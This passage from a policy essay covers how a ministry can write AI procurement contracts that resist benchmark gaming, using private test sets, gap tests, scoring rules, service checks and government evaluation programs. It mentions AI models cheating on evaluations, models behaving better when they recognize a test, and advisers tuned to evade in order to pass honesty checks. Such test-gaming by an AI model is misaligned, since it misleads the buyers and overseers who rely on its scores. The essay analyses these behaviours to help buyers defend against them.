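4. If they are far apart, the ministry reports the private score with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the ministry stops answering until it has new questions.

A vendor that improves its adviser in general can check its progress many times, because its public score keeps matching its score on the hidden questions, but tuning to the public questions uses up the budget. Dwork and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which nothing could predict the outcome, so the true accuracy of any prediction was 50%. An analyst who kept reusing an ordinary holdout to choose variables seemed to reach more than 60% accuracy, but with their method the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%.

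Both methods protect against what a vendor can learn from scores. They do nothing if the vendor has the questions.

### Testing the product that officers will use

A private score can still be for the wrong product. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government, ran into a version of this problem. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes CAISI's search for models that cheat on tests. In its advice to evaluators, CAISI says it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not state a clear preference, so CAISI learned of the difference by reading transcripts that other evaluators had posted. It now runs its programming tests offline.

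A contract can prevent a vendor from testing one setup and delivering another by listing the model version, the standing instructions, the temperature, the limit on answer length and the tools available. The ministry then tests that setup and accepts only a product that uses it. The vendor can still choose the instructions that suit its model best, which is harmless in an acceptance test as long as officers get the same instructions. The International Network advises evaluators to score every model's answers the same way, but says that how far to standardize prompts depends on the purpose of the test.

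The drawback is that each update needs a new test, which is hard to fit into the Pentagon's 30-day target for deploying new models. A buyer could run a few hundred questions after a small change to the instructions and the full test after a change of model. Fixed settings also don't help against a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test.

Requiring the vendor to disclose any training on the test costs even less. The requirement has to cover reworded and translated copies of the test, as well as data written to imitate it. If the vendor trains on any of this material and doesn't disclose it, the buyer can also use the half-truth argument from *Escobar*.

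Many vendors don't know everything in their training data. If the ministry demanded a guarantee that the data never included any test questions, careful vendors would be more hesitant to sign than careless ones. The ministry would do better to ask each vendor what it searched for, how it searched, what it found and which data it did not search.

### What does a fall on private questions prove?

The ministry can also use private questions to check a public score. Suppose the adviser gets 90% of 500 public questions right and 78% of 500 private ones. If the two sets were equally hard and the adviser had seen neither, the best estimate of its accuracy would be the average, 84%. The standard error of the difference would be:

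√(0.84 × 0.16 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.023

The 12-point gap is about 5.2 times its standard error of 2.3 points (z = 0.12 / 0.023 ≈ 5.2). Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a million tests.

This does not prove tuning, because the private questions may be harder. To check, the ministry again needs a reference model that has seen neither set. The table shows two possible results for a reference model that scores 80% on the public questions.

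| Reference model on private questions | Its fall | Adviser's extra fall | Extra fall divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 2 points | 10 points | 2.9 |
| 71% | 9 points | 3 points | 0.8 |

If the ministry gets the result in the top row, it has good reason to ask the vendor for an explanation. The whole gap in the bottom row could be due to harder questions.

The bottom row also depends on the assumption that harder questions lower every model's score by the same number of points. Suppose they instead cut every model's odds of being right by the same factor. The reference model's odds fell from 4 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1. The same factor would take the adviser from 9 to 1 to about 5.5 to 1, or 85%. Its actual score of 78% then leaves about 7 points unexplained instead of 3, and that 7-point gap is 1.9 standard errors from zero. The ministry should therefore choose its method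 of comparison before it sees the scores. NIST's report AI 800-3 describes one that estimates how hard each question is and separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on similar questions outside it. NIST tried this method on 22 models and three benchmarks.

A suitable reference model can be hard to find. One trained before the public questions appeared may be much weaker than the adviser. A recent open model may be about as good but may have learned the public answers from the web. Its score would then also drop on the private questions, which would make them look harder than they are and hide the vendor's tuning.

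The ministry can avoid most of this trouble by writing 1,000 questions together and publishing a random half. Any difference in difficulty between the halves is then due to chance, which the calculation of z already covers. A 12-point gap would show that something about the public half had raised the score, though the cause could be accidental contamination. The test would also fail to detect tuning that raises both scores, such as training the adviser to evade in the style that the grader accepts.

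### Several measures instead of one

A vendor that takes an easy route to raising one measure, such as making its adviser refuse or guess more often, will usually worsen another. A contract can prevent this by setting a limit on each measure. The limits should be separate, because if the contract averaged the measures, a vendor could offset a weakness in one by tuning for another.

Adding limits also makes a good adviser more likely to fail by bad luck. If it has a 95% chance of passing each of five unrelated tests, it passes all five only 77% of the time. The ministry can allow for this by using larger samples or setting the limits a little below the performance it hopes to get.

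Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports measuring more than accuracy. The researchers tested 14 models on twelve measures of reliability in more than 500 runs, and they describe a gap between benchmark scores and real-world results.

### Checks after delivery

The adviser's performance in actual use is the hardest measure to prepare for. Each month the ministry could draw 200 questions at random from those officers asked, remove the names and have specialists grade the answers. The adviser can't detect which questions will be graded, because the ministry selects them after they have been answered. The vendor can prepare only by making the adviser better at the kinds of questions officers ask.

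With 200 questions a month and a score near 80%, the standard error is 2.8 points. One month's sample would be enough to detect a fall from 86% to 78%, but not a fall of three points. Pooling six months of samples would cut the standard error to about 1.2 points.

Service checks come late, however, when officers have already acted on wrong answers and the ministry may have paid. A ministry can keep some leverage by withholding part of the price until the checks are complete, although vendors will charge more for the delay and the risk. Specialists may also disagree about the right answer to an unusual request. A vendor that sees every graded answer may fix only those errors, so the ministry should give it only the totals and a few examples.

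### The ministry's contract, rewritten

The ministry could replace its two thresholds (85% on a public honesty benchmark and an ECE of at most 0.05) with the terms below. The figures are invented, and a real buyer would set them after trying several models on the same questions.

1. On 500 private prompts that give the adviser a reason to lie, it answers honestly at least 70% of the time and lies at most 10% of the time.
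2. On 1,000 private questions from officers' work, an answer given with at least 75% confidence earns 1 point if it is right and loses 3 if it is wrong. All other responses earn 0. The average must be at least 0.30.
3. On 500 private questions about safety limits, an answer given with at least 97% confidence earns 1 point if it is right and loses 30 if it is wrong. The total must not be below 0.
4. The ministry runs the tests on the delivered adviser with the delivered settings. The vendor gets two attempts, with different questions each time.
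5. Before bidding, the ministry publishes 500 questions drawn at random from the same pool as those in term 2. If the adviser's accuracy is more than 5 points higher on them than on the private ones, the vendor must explain why, and the ministry may test again.
6. The vendor discloses any training on the ministry's questions, including reworded, translated or imitated versions, and describes how it searched for them.
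7. The ministry pays the last 20% of the price after six months if random samples of officers' questions also meet term 2.

Term 1 replaces the 85%, so a vendor can no longer pass just by turning lies into evasions. The adviser that reached 90% that way under MASK's rule would fail, because it answered only 35% of the prompts honestly. The ministry still needs people to grade a sample, in case the vendor has tuned its model to the judge model.

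Term 2 replaces the ECE limit and rewards confidence that officers can use. Its points match the officer's gains and losses in the earlier comparison of Models A and B. Model A, which always said 70%, scores 0 and fails, as does an adviser that answers "Unknown" to everything. Model B, which the old contract rejected, scores 0.40 and passes. The vendor does best if its adviser claims 75% confidence or more whenever, and only when, its answer is at least 75% likely to be right, much as it would under a proper scoring rule.

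The rule treats 76% and 96% confidence the same, so the adviser's confidence could be crude. The Brier score would reward finer distinctions, but it can also reward deliberately wrong answers, which score nothing under this rule.

Term 3 covers questions where a mistake does much more harm. If Model B did as well on safety limits as on everything else, its answers at 99% confidence would be right 95% of the time, and it would lose about 0.28 points per question. It would still pass a 500-question test by luck about 12% of the time, so a ministry that wanted a lower rate would need more questions. The vendor could fix the fault honestly by lowering the stated confidence to 95%. Model B would then score 0 and pass, and officers would look up the bridge limits themselves.

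Terms 4 and 7 make it less likely that the ministry pays for a product that only does well on test day. Term 5, the gap test, sets a limit of about 2.3 standard errors for an adviser that gets 80% right. An adviser that nobody tuned would exceed that limit about 1% of the time, so the term leads to questions instead of automatic rejection. Term 6 gives the ministry a claim if the vendor trains on the test and hides it.

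A vendor could still train the adviser to recognize the ministry's pressure prompts, for example, and term 7 would not catch that because it measures only accuracy and confidence. The ministry could add disguised pressure prompts to ordinary traffic after delivery.

### What governments are building

The Pentagon has asked for something close to this. On March 11, 2026, its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued a call named Mystic Depot for an evaluation harness, software that connects to an AI system, runs tests on it and scores the results. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026), the harness must work on unclassified, classified and air-gapped networks (those with no outside connection), so the government could test models without sending questions to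 a vendor's servers.

The call also seeks a method for writing benchmarks at every classification level up to top secret, and the method must address "gaming resistance". ExecutiveGov adds that the benchmarks must be adaptable as models change and set baselines with open models. Those open models could serve as reference models in a gap test, provided they have not seen the questions. Peck, a defense journalist, reports that DIU also wants to compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. That comparison would show whether officers benefit from an adviser's hedges.

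Companies had 13 days to respond to the call. DIU does not appear to have announced an award, and the published accounts of the call don't describe how it will measure resistance to gaming. One way would be to test this before using the benchmark. DIU could give a team of engineers the public materials and a fixed budget, tell them to raise a small model's score as cheaply as they can, and check how much of the gain carries over to new questions. If only 2 points of a 10-point gain carried over, DIU would know how much to discount a vendor's score.

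NIST is developing a program of hidden tests called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Its road map has four phases, and in the current one NIST will accept only a "very limited number" of models and tests (NIST, 2026). NIST intends the finished program to cover hundreds of tasks and to protect sensitive but unclassified government data. Organizations that supply data get measurements of top models on it, so an agency could in principle submit its own questions. In one task in *AITE Test Results*, a model reads an image from quantum computing research and gives probabilities for three possible answers. NIST scores these by mean squared error, much like a Brier score, and publishes a 95% interval with each result. The program would not yet suit a ministry choosing an AI adviser, because NIST makes the results public and warns in its *FAQs* against expecting similar results on new data and tasks.

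CAISI released draft guidance on benchmark testing, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says it is mainly for technical staff who run evaluations, but that sound practices can also inform procurement. The International Network's guidance builds on that draft and is for outside evaluators. It advises them to define what they are measuring before choosing a benchmark, design the test around real conditions of use, and check automatic grading against human judgment on a representative sample. It also warns that automated grading can push evaluators toward measuring whatever is easy for a machine to score.

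The network's guidance leaves out tests of propensities, such as honesty under pressure. It gives agencies useful advice on testing an adviser's knowledge but very little on testing whether its answers reflect that knowledge.

### Is it fair to hide the test?

Bidders can reasonably object to secret questions. In an ordinary US competition, the solicitation must state the significant factors the agency will consider and their relative importance. A vendor that doesn't know what the ministry will test may also build the wrong product.

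Most of this information can be public without giving the questions away. The ministry can publish the topics, the sources officers use, the scoring rules, the settings it will record, the pass marks and a random sample of questions. Schools do the same when they publish a syllabus and past papers but not this year's exam. NIST's face recognition tests work similarly.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faulty questions, and OpenAI's audits found many in public programming benchmarks. After the award, the ministry could let each bidder see the questions it failed, consider challenges, rescore every bidder if a question is faulty, and then retire the set. That makes the decision easier to defend in a protest, but the ministry has to pay for new questions next time.

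A test built from real requests also favors the incumbent if its adviser's service to the ministry has given it records of what officers ask. Publishing the sample to all bidders narrows this advantage, as does barring the incumbent from training on the records. DIU's call forbids a "systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors", but that requirement covers the testing system and can't remove what an incumbent has learned in service.

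DIU has more freedom than most buyers. In its general terms for this kind of call, DIU describes its notices as broader problem statements than traditional solicitations and reserves the right to prefer vendors whose solutions show more potential for its mission. This freedom makes private tests easier to use, but it leaves a losing company with fewer specific commitments to hold DIU to.

### Who pays for the tests?

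Independent testing needs people who can write questions, run models and interpret the results, and the ministry's rewritten contract would take a lot of their time. The first attempt requires 2,000 private questions and 500 public ones. At an hour and a half each, that is 3,750 hours, or about two years of one person's work. If a year of work costs $150,000, the questions cost about $300,000. That is 1.5% of a $20 million contract, but more than the full price of a $200,000 tool. For a small purchase, the ministry could still use a shorter private test, or rely on service checks and the right to cancel.

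Agencies can share the cost of testing, since many of them ask similar questions about regulations and supplies. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal benchmarking hub, led by the Pentagon's AI office and the Defense Innovation Unit. Vendors would gain more by tuning to a shared test, because the higher score would help them in every competition that uses it. The hub would therefore have to replace its questions more often than a single agency would.

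In 2021 the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) sought testing services for the department and the rest of the government under agreements with a combined ceiling of more than $249 million, as Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported. JAIC later gave agreements to 79 vendors, with a ceiling of up to $15 million each. Those ceilings don't show how much the government spent, or whether anyone used the agreements to test a product before the government accepted it.

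The independent auditors that Brundage and colleagues propose are another option, but their value depends largely on who hires them. A vendor that pays for its own audit can choose a lenient firm, and an auditor that hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient. If the ministry picks the auditor and adds the fee to the contract price, the vendor still bears part of the cost but can't choose an auditor to get a better score.
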